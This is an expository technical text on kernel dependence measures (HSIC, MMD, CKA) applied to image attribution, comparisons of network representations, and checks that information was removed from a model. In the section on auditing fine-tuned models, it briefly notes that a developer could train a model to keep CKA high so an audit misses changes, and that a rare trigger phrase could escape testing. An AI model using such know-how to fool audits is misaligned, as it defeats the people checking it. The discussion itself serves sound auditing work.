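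Normalising HSIC by the geometric mean of the self-HSICs, as CONDOR does with its residuals, cancels only one of the two factors of p(1 − p). The minority attribute then scores about eight times higher than the other, although its squared MMD is a hundred times larger. When unnormalised HSIC is used as a training penalty, the same strength λ puts 163 times less weight on a given gap if one group is 2% of the data than if the two groups are equal in size. Penalising the squared MMD between the groups instead removes this imbalance, but the estimate for the small group is noisier, particularly when a training batch contains only a few of its members.

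## Finding the image regions a classifier relies on

An auditor who can run a model can alter an input and see how the output changes. Attribution methods for image classifiers often do this by hiding parts of a picture. They give each region an importance score, usually displayed as a heat map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) applied HSIC to this task. Its method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model that a company offers through a web service.

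### Scoring patches with random masks

The method divides an image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and draws a random mask of 49 bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The auditor blacks out the patches whose bit is 0, runs the model on the masked image, and records an output such as the score for "puma", then repeats this with several hundred masks. The importance of a patch is the HSIC between its bit and the output, with the equality kernel on the bit and a Gaussian kernel on the output. Because the bit has two equally likely values, this HSIC equals 1/8 of the squared MMD between the outputs with the patch shown and those with it hidden.

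In the lending examples, a decision could depend on group merely because group was associated with postcode. That cannot happen here, because the auditor chose at random which patches to show. On average, the other 48 patches are visible equally often whether a given patch is shown or hidden, so any difference in the model's output beyond chance must be caused by showing that patch. The score is therefore experimental evidence about the model, but only about its behaviour on masked versions of this one image.

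The dependence score has no sign, so a patch that lowers the classifier's "puma" output when visible, perhaps because it contains a dog, can rank as high as the puma's face. RISE, an older method that averages the random masks weighted by the model's outputs, keeps the sign. When each patch is equally likely to be shown or hidden, RISE ranks patches by the model's mean output when they are visible.

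Novello and colleagues also use the raw HSIC values without a significance threshold. An auditor could add one by shuffling each patch's bits across the masks, but 49 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on an image where no patch matters.

### Origins in sensitivity analysis

The method comes from global sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary all the uncertain inputs of a simulator at once to learn which ones affect its output. Their standard measure, the first-order Sobol index, is Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y), the share of the output's variance that input X explains by itself. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (Da Veiga, 2013) generalizes this by comparing the distribution of the output with its distribution when one input is fixed. Comparing only the means gives the unnormalized Sobol index. Other comparisons give mutual information and related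 measures of dependence, which led Da Veiga to propose HSIC as a sensitivity index.

Comparing whole distributions can reveal effects that comparing means would miss. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 when patch A is hidden. When A is visible, it outputs 1 if patch B is visible and 0 if B is hidden. If B is visible half the time, the mean output is 0.5 whether or not A is visible, so A's first-order Sobol index is zero. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is positive because the outputs vary only when A is visible. This may partly explain why *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) found dependence measures more sensitive than Sobol indices to interactions between inputs.

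HSIC was also attractive because it needs fewer model runs. *New statistical methodology for second level global sensitivity analysis* (Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent-Bonneau, 2019), which applies its method to a simulated nuclear reactor accident, estimates that HSIC needs a few hundred simulator runs, compared with tens of thousands for Sobol indices. The number of runs does not grow with the number of inputs, because HSIC can use the same sample for all of them. For images, this means using the same masks for all 49 patches.

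Fel had already helped adapt Sobol indices to images, using masks with a continuous range of values, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes. Novello and colleagues calculate that, for an image divided into d patches, an efficient Sobol design needs p × (d + 2) runs of the model for an error on the order of 1/√p, while HSIC needs p. With 49 patches, Sobol therefore needs 51 times as many runs. However, this compares error rates for two different quantities, and the measured saving was much smaller.

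### Patches that matter only together

Scoring each patch separately can miss patches that affect the answer only in combination. Novello and colleagues illustrate this with a function of three variables, which can be restated in terms of patches. Suppose a model answers "yes" only when patch 1 is visible and exactly one of patches 2 and 3 is visible. Hiding patch 2 changes some answers from "yes" to "no" and equally many from "no" to "yes", and the same holds for patch 3. Both patches therefore score zero, although the answer depends on them.

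An auditor could instead compute HSIC between a pair of bits and the output, but that value includes each patch's separate effect. With Gaussian kernels and 10,000 samples, Novello and colleagues obtained 0.0136 for variables 1 and 2, which do not interact as a pair, and only 0.0029 for variables 2 and 3, which do. Subtracting the two single scores does not fix this, because it gives about −0.004 for variables 1 and 2, and a squared distance cannot be negative.

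The subtraction does work with a kernel of a particular form. For a set A of patches and two masks m and m′, Novello and colleagues use

k_A(m, m′) = ∏ (1 + k₀(m_i, m′_i)), taken over the patches i in A,

where k₀ is 1/2 if the two bits are equal and −1/2 if they differ. For patches i and j, multiplying out gives four terms: 1, k₀ for patch i, k₀ for patch j, and the product of the two k₀ values. HSIC for a sum of kernels on the mask is the sum of their HSICs, and the constant 1 contributes nothing. The pair's HSIC is therefore the two single scores plus an interaction score:

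HSIC(i × j) = HSIC((M_i, M_j), y) − HSIC(M_i, y) − HSIC(M_j, y)

Here M_i is the bit for patch i and y is the output. Because k₀ averages to zero over a fair coin toss, the interaction score excludes each patch's separate effect. It equals 1/16 of the squared MMD between the outputs when the two patches are in the same state (both shown or both hidden) and the outputs when exactly one is shown.

The general result is due to Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*. If the inputs are independent and each has a kernel that averages to zero, the HSIC between all the inputs and the output splits exactly into one term for every subset of inputs. Any kernel k can be adjusted to meet the second condition:

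k₀(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − E[k(x, T)] · E[k(x′, T)] / E[k(T, T′)]

where T and T′ are independent draws of the input. For the equality kernel and a fair coin, the subtracted term is (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/2, which gives the k₀ above. The first condition rarely holds for data that an auditor finds, but it holds for masks drawn by independent coin tosses.

In the three-patch model, with the equality kernel on the answer, the dependence splits into 1/16 for patch 1 alone, 1/32 for patches 2 and 3 together, and 1/64 for all three. All other terms are zero. Because the three-patch term is nonzero, even a complete list of pairs leaves out part of the dependence here.

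These numbers also show a problem with comparing terms of different orders. If each bit is coded as +1 or −1, the output can be written as a sum of products of bits, in which all three effects have coefficients of size 1/4. Their scores differ only because each additional patch adds another factor of 1/2 from k₀. Replacing k₀ with 2k₀ would make the three scores equal and still meet Da Veiga's condition.

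Novello and colleagues make such a comparison for a photograph of a puma. The strongest single patch, covering the eye and forehead, scores 8.2, and the interaction between the left and right whiskers scores 9.2. They conclude that the whiskers' interaction matters more than the eye and forehead. Using 2k₀ instead of k₀ would change the scores to 16.4 and 36.8, so the ranking would stay the same here, but a closer one might change. They also chose the images by hand to show interactions, and 9.2 is the largest score among 1,176 pairs. They did not test whether chance could produce it.

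### Sharing out the total with Shapley values

An auditor who wants one number per patch, with interactions included, can use Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the features before it, averaged over all orders of joining. Da Veiga's 2021 paper defined Shapley values for both HSIC and MMD. When the decomposition above holds, Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. In the three-patch model, patch 1 gets 62% of the total HSIC, and patches 2 and 3, which score zero individually, get 19% each.

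Computing Shapley values directly requires evaluating all 2^d subsets of d features. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives a shortcut that works only for kernels that are a product of one factor per feature, such as the Gaussian. The method removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1. The sum over subsets then reduces to polynomials that a program can compute recursively, in time that grows with the square of d. The paper applies this method to predictions from kernel models and to estimates of HSIC and MMD.

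In one experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues compared two datasets of 20 variables. The first ten variables had the same normal distribution in both datasets, while the last ten were normal in one and followed a heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution in the other. The last ten received positive shares of the MMD, as they should. The first ten received negative shares, which the researchers interpret as reducing the discrepancy.

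A simpler explanation is that this is a side effect of the kernel. If a variable has the same distribution in both datasets and is independent of the rest, including it multiplies MMD² by the average value of its kernel factor. For a Gaussian kernel that average is below 1, so an irrelevant variable always appears to reduce the difference. The factor 1 + k₀ averages exactly 1, so using it gives an irrelevant patch a share of zero.

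"Exact" also refers only to the sum over subsets. The HSIC that the Shapley values divide among the patches is still estimated from a limited number of masks, and the estimate can be very poor when there are many patches. With all 49 patches in the kernel, a mask's similarity to itself is 1.5⁴⁹, or about 400 million, while its similarity to a typical other mask is about 0.001. In a sample of several hundred masks, each mask is then similar only to itself, and the estimated total HSIC is almost the same whether or not the output depends on the masks. Merging the patches into a handful of regions before computing Shapley values would avoid this.

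### Speed and fidelity

Novello and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and four classifiers. They scored the heat maps mainly with two fidelity metrics. Deletion blacks out pixels from the most important to the least and measures the area under the curve of the model's score, so a low value means that the score fell quickly. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high value is better. The results for the classifier ResNet50 were:

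| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.10 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.13 |

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets. With 764 masks, HSIC was more than eight times as fast as RISE and about five times as fast as the Sobol method. Nearly all the time is spent running the model, so HSIC is faster because it needs fewer masks. Grad-CAM++ was faster still, but it uses the network's internal activations and gradients, which an outside auditor often can't access.

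Among methods that use only outputs, HSIC had the best Deletion scores on all four classifiers, and RISE had the best Insertion scores. Novello and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because a sharply focused map makes the classifier's score drop quickly under Deletion, while a diffuse map like RISE's adds useful secondary detail early under Insertion. A third metric, μFidelity, correlates the importance of random sets of pixels with the drop in score when those pixels are hidden. Its error bars were too wide to separate the leading methods.

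They also tested YOLOv4, which draws boxes around objects, on 1,000 images from the COCO dataset. They combined the position of the box, the class probabilities and the model's confidence that the box held an object into a single output number. HSIC took 34 seconds per image with 764 masks. D-RISE, the version of RISE for object detection, took 155 seconds and Kernel SHAP took 192, each with 5,000 samples. HSIC had the best Insertion and μFidelity scores but the worst Deletion score, 0.088 against 0.074 and 0.070, the reverse of its pattern on ImageNet. In one image the detector had labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner.

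### What masking can distort

About 95% of the masks hide between 18 and 31 of the 49 patches, and the chance that a mask leaves the whole picture visible is 1 in 2⁴⁹. The scores therefore measure how the classifier behaves on pictures that are roughly half black squares, and it was probably never trained on such pictures. It may respond to the edges of the squares, or rely on a patch only because more informative patches are hidden.

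Hiding one region at a time keeps the image closer to the original. *Hide and Seek* (2026) hides one whole concept at a time, such as the mouth in a picture of a smiling face, and records the change in the predicted probability of a class such as "male", for one image or across a dataset. But this approach misses redundant evidence. If the classifier needs only one of a cat's eyes, hiding either eye alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Random masks sometimes hide both eyes, so each eye gets a positive HSIC score.

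The replacement colour matters too. If a patch is already black, turning it black leaves the image unchanged, so its score is zero however much the classifier relies on it. An HSIC map made with a black baseline could therefore miss most of a black cat. A grey baseline would fix this example but create the same problem for grey objects. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports its fidelity scores separately for black and mean-coloured baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline and how they perturbed the input.

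Fidelity metrics can't settle whether these distortions matter, because they mask images as well. Deletion asks how the model reacts to blacked-out pixels, which is also what the HSIC score measures. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, include methods that exploit this overlap directly. Greedy search repeatedly adds whichever region most improves the model's response to the masked image. On photographs that the classifier ResNet-101 labelled correctly, they found:

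| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.227 | 0.625 |
| RISE | 0.248 | 0.622 |
| Greedy search | 0.130 | 0.841 |

Greedy search needed about 4,100 runs of the model per image. Its better scores are meaningful if the auditor wants a small set of regions that is enough to restore the prediction. They are weaker evidence of what the classifier relies on in the intact image, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the metrics score. Gu and colleagues also point out that scoring regions one by one can miss evidence that is useful only in combination, and their method, TRACE, searches over whole sets of regions instead.

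Agreement between RISE and HSIC heat maps is limited evidence that either is accurate, because both methods hide parts of the image and could share the same errors. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked people to click on the part of an image that mattered to a model, scored the clicks against RISE maps, and repeated the analysis with HSIC maps as a check. The HSIC maps peaked in regions that RISE also rated highly. The six models ranked similarly on click scores under the two methods, with a rank correlation of 0.714, but with so few models a correlation that strong has a p-value of 0.11.

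## Comparing what two networks represent

Two classifiers can rely on the same parts of an image and still represent it differently internally. Comparing their activations directly is hard because the networks may have different numbers of neurons, and the twelfth neuron in one need not correspond to the twelfth neuron in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) avoids this problem by comparing Gram matrices, which record how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. If both networks process the same n inputs, every layer's Gram matrix is n × n, however many neurons the layer has.

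### CKA as a normalised HSIC

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the HSIC between two representations, normalised in the same way as squared distance correlation:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)]

K and L are the two Gram matrices. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the centred matrices, with a range from 0 to 1. With linear kernels the formula becomes

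CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Most studies use the linear version, because Kornblith and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel usually gave similar results.

For example, suppose four job applicants cover every combination of high or low experience and group A or B. A layer has two neurons. The first outputs +3 for high experience and −3 for low, and the second outputs +1 for group A and −1 for group B. Each applicant has a similarity of 10 with themselves, 8 with the applicant who shares only their experience level, −8 with the one who shares only their group, and −10 with the one who shares neither.

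Now suppose that fine-tuning sets the group neuron to zero. The four similarities become 9, 9, −9 and −9. Multiplying the old and new tables entry by entry and adding up gives 1,296. The old table multiplied by itself gives 1,312 and the new one gives 1,296, so CKA is 1,296/√(1,312 × 1,296) = 0.994. The same calculation for other changes gives:

| Change to the layer | CKA with the original | Can a linear readout recover group? |
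|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | 1 | Yes |
| Multiply both neurons by 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Set the group neuron to zero | 0.994 | No |
| Triple the group neuron | 0.78 | Yes |
| Add eight copies of the group neuron | 0.78 | Yes |

Tripling the group neuron removes no information, yet it lowers CKA far more than deleting the neuron does. The reason is that linear CKA weights each direction in activation space by its variance. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting the score as

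CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² / √(Σ λ_i² · Σ μ_j²)

where u_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of one centred Gram matrix, and v_j and μ_j are those of the other. In the original layer, experience has nine times the variance of group, so group hardly counts. Copying a neuron raises its weight just as scaling does, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive linear CKA towards zero.

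Linear CKA stays the same when a constant is added to a neuron's activations, when all activations are multiplied by one number, or when the activation space is rotated or reflected, which includes reordering the neurons. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Earlier researchers had wanted a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear transformation, since adjusting the next layer's weights could undo such a transformation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such measure gives the same score to all representations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which makes it useless for layers with more neurons than test inputs.

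### Matching layers across separately trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each from a different random starting point. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth if the measure is good.

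| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (best version) | 15.1% |
| CCA (best version) | 10.6% |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the most strongly correlated directions in two representations, regardless of how much variance they carry. SVCCA does the same after discarding low-variance directions. Neither matched layers much better than guessing, which would succeed about one time in ten. Normalising HSIC also made a large difference, presumably because raw HSIC gives higher scores to layers with larger activations. The measures differed much less on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where all of them found a fair share of the matches.

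The experiment shows that CKA can rank layers by similarity, but not what a score of 0.9 means or whether two layers with a high score do the same job. Kornblith and colleagues did find one case in which CKA agreed with a functional test. In a network eight times the usual depth, CKA showed that more than half the layers closely resembled the last one, and classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through the network. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) is similarly limited in what it concludes from high CKA between late layers. It concludes that these layers refine the features little, but need not be copies of each other.

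### What CKA implies about decodable information

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect CKA to what a simple decoder could read from each network. They take a target z, a list with one number per input, and fit a linear readout to each representation. The fit maximises the average product of target and readout, minus a penalty on the squared weights. The two readouts are then proportional to Kz and Lz, where K and L are the centred linear Gram matrices. The inner product zᵀKLz measures how well the readouts agree.

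Averaging zᵀKLz over random targets z with uncorrelated values of equal variance gives tr(KL), the numerator of CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the normalised average agreement between the two networks' readouts over all such targets. Nearly all of these targets are arbitrary labellings of the inputs that nobody would want to predict. The penalty on the readout weights also shrinks readouts of low-variance features. If the penalty instead applies to the size of the readout, the same averaging gives a form of CCA, which ignores variance.

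An auditor who cares about one attribute can skip the averaging and use that attribute as z. Harvey and colleagues suggest that fixed targets may suit comparisons driven by a specific hypothesis. In the example, with z = +1 for group A and −1 for group B, the original layer gives a readout proportional to z. The layer with the deleted neuron gives zero for everyone, so its agreement with the original is zero, although CKA is 0.994. The layer with the tripled neuron gives a readout proportional to the original one, so the two agree perfectly after normalisation.

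Harvey and colleagues also study Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two sets of activations after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average. But two networks can have similar readouts on average and still have a large Procrustes distance when the difference between their Gram matrices is spread over many dimensions, so Procrustes distance is the stricter test.

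### Changing CKA without changing the network's function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the points in a representation move together. They take a copy of the representation and shift a subset of its points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

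r/(1 − r) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √D

Here r is the share of points that moved, m is their average position before the move, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points, with the overall mean at zero. D is the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which measures the effective number of dimensions. When the gap is wide enough, the copy's Gram matrix encodes almost nothing except which side of the gap each input is on.

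The moved subset can be a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25 and an outlier that started at a typical length, CKA approaches 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved. Outliers can also raise CKA. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

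They then moved points in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, in directions that kept the classes separable by the same boundaries. CKA fell close to zero, although one linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the points correctly both before and after the move. Moving the point for a single image also lowered CKA sharply, but that point had to be moved much further.

These shifts were artificial, so Davari and colleagues also changed CKA through training. They took a classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it to match a chosen pattern of CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could make the first and last layers look alike by CKA, or make all the layers look different, with 85.4% accuracy in both cases. Networks trained to match other patterns, including a Christmas tree and a goblin, scored between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one altered network they examined,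 the training had pushed some points of a single class away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest.

High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between the early layers was high, but the filters in those layers were very different and not equally useful for classification. They advise particular caution with models whose training procedure is unknown, such as downloaded pretrained models, and recommend using several measures together.

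### Bias when dimensions outnumber inputs

The usual estimate of CKA is also too high when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. If both representations have p dimensions and there are n inputs, it simplifies to

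CKA ≈ p/(p + n + 1)

Two unrelated representations with 4,096 dimensions score about 0.80 on 1,024 inputs and about 0.29 on 10,000. These scores come from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each input is similar only to itself. Both Gram matrices then have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them look alike.

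The debiased estimator removes the diagonal and adjusts the centring, which gives an unbiased estimate of each HSIC in the formula. The score then ranges from −1 to 1 and can be slightly negative. Because the estimates are unbiased, researchers can save memory by averaging them over small batches before taking the ratio, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) does.

Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. The ordinary CKA estimate was high even after the researchers shuffled which brain response went with which picture. For magnetoencephalography, it was no higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it showed a small positive alignment for functional MRI but not for magnetoencephalography.

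Real activations usually have far fewer effective dimensions than neurons. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of ordinary linear CKA over all shuffles of the inputs:

√(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1)

where D_X and D_Y are the participation ratios of the two centred representations. For the four applicants, comparing the original layer with the one that lost its group neuron gives a chance level of 0.37. For debiased CKA the average over shuffles is exactly zero, and with 1,024 inputs its standard deviation is only 0.0014.

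This formula helps reconcile two findings about noise. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to language-model representations raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. Strong, high-dimensional noise in one representation makes its Gram matrix nearly diagonal, which pulls ordinary CKA towards √(D/(n − 1)), where D is the participation ratio of the other representation. Such noise therefore raises or lowers CKA depending on whether the score started below or above this value.

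Debiasing does not fix CKA's sensitivity to outliers or to the scale of individual features. It also assumes access to the whole layer. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that the denominator of debiased CKA remains biased when researchers record only a sample of neurons.

### Do capable models converge?

A dispute about large models shows how much these corrections can matter. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its main measure was nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, this measure lists the k most similar inputs according to each network and computes the share that appears in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range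 of tasks overlapped more with each other. When language models read captions and vision models saw the matching pictures, better language models overlapped more with the vision models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found the same upward trend with ordinary CKA, but argued that two side effects of model size could produce it. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more opportunities for a high score.

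To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs 200 times in their simulations and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the observed score s is below τ. When s was a maximum over layers, they recomputed it for every shuffle. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

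Shi and colleagues showed that the calibration itself can remove the trend. For example, if a small model's best layer pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model's scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, the calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.25, so the small model now ranks higher. The layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the highest observed score. A large model's calibrated score can therefore understate a real match because another of its layers has many effective dimensions.

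They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models:

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With debiased CKA, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 in every family. The trend in calibrated CKA also kept its sign when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. However, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum did not help on LLaMA-1, where the trend was still −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Preprocessing reversed the BLOOMZ trend in CKA at the middle layer. After subtracting the chance level, the trend was 0.70 with extreme activations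 clipped first, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −1.00 without clipping.

Gröger and colleagues' shuffles remain a valid test of whether the best match exceeds chance, but the calibrated score is a poor scale for comparing models of different sizes. Their results therefore leave the question of global convergence open.

Nearest-neighbour overlap depends on the number of images compared. When Shi and colleagues increased that number from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models with k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level, k/(n − 1), fell faster, so the overlap went from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. Adding images also brings each image's ten nearest neighbours closer, so overlap requires agreement on finer distinctions.

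Researchers also disagree about whether models that share neighbours but not distances have other structure in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports convergence in minimum spanning trees, which connect all inputs by the shortest total length of links, and argues that convergence is therefore more than local. This convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence repeats the finding that models share neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but accepts that there is no agreement on what models converge to.

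### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor with two versions of one model can avoid some of these problems. The layers correspond, so the auditor can compare matching layers with debiased CKA on the same inputs instead of searching for the best match. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images.

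A useful baseline compares the original with several harmless fine-tuned versions that had a similar amount of training. If those score between 0.97 and 0.99 and the audited version scores 0.80, its training changed the layer an unusual amount. Shuffling the inputs gives a poor baseline here because it only tests whether the original and audited versions are related at all, which they obviously are.

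A low CKA score is a reason to investigate, and the first layer where CKA falls is a reasonable place to start. A few outliers or a rescaled feature could lower the score even if the model's behaviour did not change. The auditor can recompute CKA without the inputs that have the largest activations, then compare the two versions' outputs and their readouts for specific attributes. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, became less aligned with language models after fine-tuning on image classification. That result shows that CLIP's representation changed, but not whether it lost any particular ability.

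A high CKA score shows that the main, high-variance structure survived on the tested inputs. It cannot rule out the loss or gain of a low-variance feature, such as the group neuron in the example, or a response to a rare trigger phrase that no test input contains. A developer who knows that the auditor will use CKA could also train the model to keep the score high, much as Davari and colleagues did.

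Even a CKA of exactly 1 does not guarantee that two networks give the same outputs. If fine-tuning swaps the experience and group neurons but leaves the next layer unchanged, group reaches that layer through the connection that used to carry experience. A model that ranked applicants by experience would then rank them by group. A measure for comparing unrelated networks has to ignore such rearrangements, because neurons are arranged differently in each network. But a fine-tuned model starts with the original's arrangement, so the auditor can also measure the ordinary distance between the two versions' activations, neuron by neuron, which would reveal the swap.

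## Checking that information has been removed from a model

Developers sometimes change a model to remove information from it, such as applicants' gender or a customer's private data. Comparing the versions before and after can show that the model changed, but not that the information is gone. HSIC directly measures the dependence between the model's representation and the information they meant to remove. Developers can also train a model to lower HSIC, which makes a low value harder to interpret if the auditor relies on the same statistic.

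### Moving a protected attribute out of a classifier's input

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep information about protected attributes out of the layer that makes the decision. Fairness penalties usually act on a model's outputs, but FairSplit acts on the representation, splitting its coordinates into a Fair Space, which is the final layer's only input, and a Sensitive Space. Training lowers the HSIC between the Fair Space and the attribute and raises it between the Sensitive Space and the attribute, so that the Sensitive Space can hold the information removed from the Fair Space.

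A mask assigns each coordinate to one of the two spaces. Let V_class be the coordinate's variance among items with the same label, and V_group its variance among people in the same group. The mask value is

b = V_group / (V_class + V_group)

A coordinate joins the Fair Space if a running average of b is above 1/2, meaning the coordinate varies less within classes than within groups. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the mask.

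One test used photographs of celebrities, with "attractive" as the label to predict and gender as the protected attribute. An ordinary network gave this label to men and women at rates 52.8 percentage points apart, and FairSplit reduced the gap to 18.3 points. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 84.5 to 80.4. An HSIC penalty on the whole representation, without the split, left a gap of 26.6 points. On the Adult income data, FairSplit cut the gap from 19.4 points to 1.0, and average precision fell from 76.7 to 72.9. FairSplit depends on accurate labels for the protected attribute, and the improvement disappeared when 30% of the gender labels for the photographs were wrong.

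### What a zero covariance leaves behind

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between groups, using HSIC with linear kernels. These kernels reduce HSIC to squared covariances, here between the representation z and the group indicators s_g, which are 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else:

HSIC = Σ_g ‖Cov(z, s_g)‖² = Σ_g p_g² ‖ξ_g − ξ‖²

Here p_g is the group's share of the population, ξ_g is its mean representation and ξ is the overall mean. HSIC is therefore zero exactly when all groups have the same mean representation. A linear final layer then gives every group the same average output. When HSIC is positive, the largest gap between groups' average outputs is at most a constant times √(d · HSIC), where d is the number of coordinates in the Fair Space. In the trained models, the bound was between 2.0 and 14.3 times the actual gap.

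Groups can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often for members of group A, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often for members of group B. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so HSIC with linear kernels is zero, but the product of the two activations always identifies the group. If the groups are equal in size, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 on the activations is 0.093.

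FairSplit trains with a Gaussian kernel on the representation, so it should penalise such patterns, yet much of the information survived. Shkabrii and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted probes, which are classifiers that predict the attribute from the representation. They scored the probes on test data by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each group:

| Dataset and attribute | Chance | Linear probe, ordinary network | Linear probe, Fair Space | Nonlinear probe, ordinary network | Nonlinear probe, Fair Space |
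|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 50% | 71.7% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| UTKFace, race | 33% | 69.4% | 48.9% | 68.2% | 60.6% |
| COMPAS, gender and age | 25% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 35.2% |

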